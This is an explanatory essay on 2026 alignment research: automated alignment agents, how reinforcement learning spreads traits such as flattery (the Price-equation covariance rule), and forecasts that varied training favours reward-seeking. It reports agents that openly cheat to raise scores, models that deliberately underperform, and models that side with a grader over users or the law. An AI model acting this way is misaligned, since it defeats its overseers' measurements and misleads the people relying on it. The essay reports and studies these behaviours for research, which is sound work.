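Experiments can improve a method that nobody can explain, if someone can measure the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner relied on this to automate alignment research in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. AI agents chose training methods and data to reduce ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents also had to keep the models' general abilities largely intact.

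The agents found improvements for all ten. Anthropic reports that the best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The last result partly addresses Steinhardt's concern about size, though frontier models are larger than these by much more than a factor of 4.7.

For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would therefore reach 94 with the agents' ideas and 68 with the researchers'. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because their figure averages the best ideas they found through repeated testing, whereas the human figure averages people's ideas without selecting the best.

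Getting an AI system to score well is also easier than getting it to behave well. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organization Arcadia Impact in which agents worked to raise a score. Some agents cheated openly, and the researchers could not predict when. Others misunderstood what the score was meant to represent. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and people who looked through them often got the wrong impression.

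*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such problems could have catastrophic results even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. If a company uses each generation of agents to assemble the safety evidence for the next, and the agents make mistakes that people can't spot, everyone could conclude from the evidence that a dangerously misaligned system is safe. The study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoids this difficulty because benchmarks already existed for its ten failures, but companies would most need help with questions that have no good benchmark.

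Experience with frontier models is less encouraging than the study of small ones. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, because a method can work on an unseen test of deception and still have no effect in a setting unlike any of the tests.

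Lindsey's team has responded by shifting from seeking a full account of a network's mechanisms to research likely to help within 6 to 18 months. One example is monitoring a model's internal activity for misbehaviour that doesn't appear in its writing. Nanda and colleagues announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. The two largest company teams to describe their plans have therefore moved further from the complete explanations that a proof about a network would require.

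Steinhardt, now at the nonprofit Transluce, wants to improve the tests themselves. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an AI system on a large collection of experiments on another model. Someone could ask the system, for example, under what conditions that model deliberately underperforms. The system would turn the question into a criterion that an experiment can check, then produce the data. Writing such a criterion is much like writing a specification and can go wrong in the same way.

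### Predicting which traits training will spread

If alignment training works only in narrow contexts, researchers need to know what else training changes. They have mostly discussed this in words. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for how the rewards in reinforcement learning make some of a model's traits more common and others rarer. Teun van der Weij wrote it with colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, all of which are known mainly for experiments or for building models.

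A closely related calculation shows how a trait can spread without being rewarded. Suppose a model gives four kinds of answer, and a training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and that of each wrong answer by 0.8.

| Answer | Probability before | Multiplier | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and flattering | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Correct and plain | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
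| Wrong and flattering | 10% | 0.8 | 8% |
| Wrong and plain | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

Flattery rises from 40% to 44%, although the reward depends only on correctness. It rises because flattering answers happened to be correct more often. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the general rule. If *s* measures how much of a trait an answer has, and *ω* is the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability, then the average level *T* of the trait changes by

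Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

the covariance of the two, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. In the example it is 0.04. A further term appears if the measurement itself changes during training, as it may when researchers read the trait from a model's internal activity. Biologists know the full formula as the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection.

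Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and it earned a reward only for correct answers. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, then measured how strongly wrong suggestions influenced the model. The formula closely matched the measured changes.

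The formula follows from the definitions and holds for every training step, which makes the match less surprising. The experiment shows that samples are enough to estimate the change and identify its source. But calculating *ω* also requires the model's probabilities after the step, so forecasting the change requires a further assumption about how training determines *ω*.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assumes that each batch of training strengthens a behaviour in proportion to *π* × *Ā*, where *π* is the share of answers that show the behaviour and *Ā* is how far their average reward exceeds the average for all answers to the same question. If answers with the behaviour score *g* higher on average than the others, then *Ā* is (1 − *π*)*g*, so the strengthening is proportional to *π*(1 − *π*)*g*. For the same *g*, a behaviour found in half of all answers is therefore strengthened about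 25 times as much as one found in 1%. The report compares such predictions with the outcomes of 318 training runs and finds that a behaviour's initial frequency and its advantage under the reward together predicted its later course better than initial frequency alone.

Van der Weij and colleagues' more important prediction for safety is that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies that work in many settings, such as working out what the grader wants and providing it. Suppose a company has enough computing for 10,000 training updates. If it divides them evenly among 10 kinds of task, the skills specific to each kind get 1,000 updates, but if it divides them among 1,000 kinds, those skills get only 10. A strategy that earns rewards on every kind of task benefits from all 10,000 in both cases.

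*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. A commenter pointed out that the effect depends on whether a strategy learned in one setting carries over to others. Another noted that arithmetic also carries over well, so a broadly useful strategy need not be harmful.

Researchers could test the prediction by training copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, using the same total compute for each copy. Apollo and OpenAI have already developed a way to measure the outcome. They use invented documents to teach a model that its grader favors one thing but its users want or the law requires something else, and then see which the model follows. Researchers would first need to confirm that reward-seeking carries over between the tasks. If it does, and the copies with more varied training do not side with the grader more often, the prediction is wrong.

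Apollo and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning made one of OpenAI's models side with its grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too narrow to produce it, or the effect may be peculiar to OpenAI's model. Only an experiment that changes only the variety of training tasks can distinguish these explanations.

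The simplified model in *Physics of RL* also predicts how varied training must be for reward-seeking to win out. Each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the required variety grows by the same factor. Researchers could test this by making reward-seeking more common in some copies of an AI model than in others before training them.
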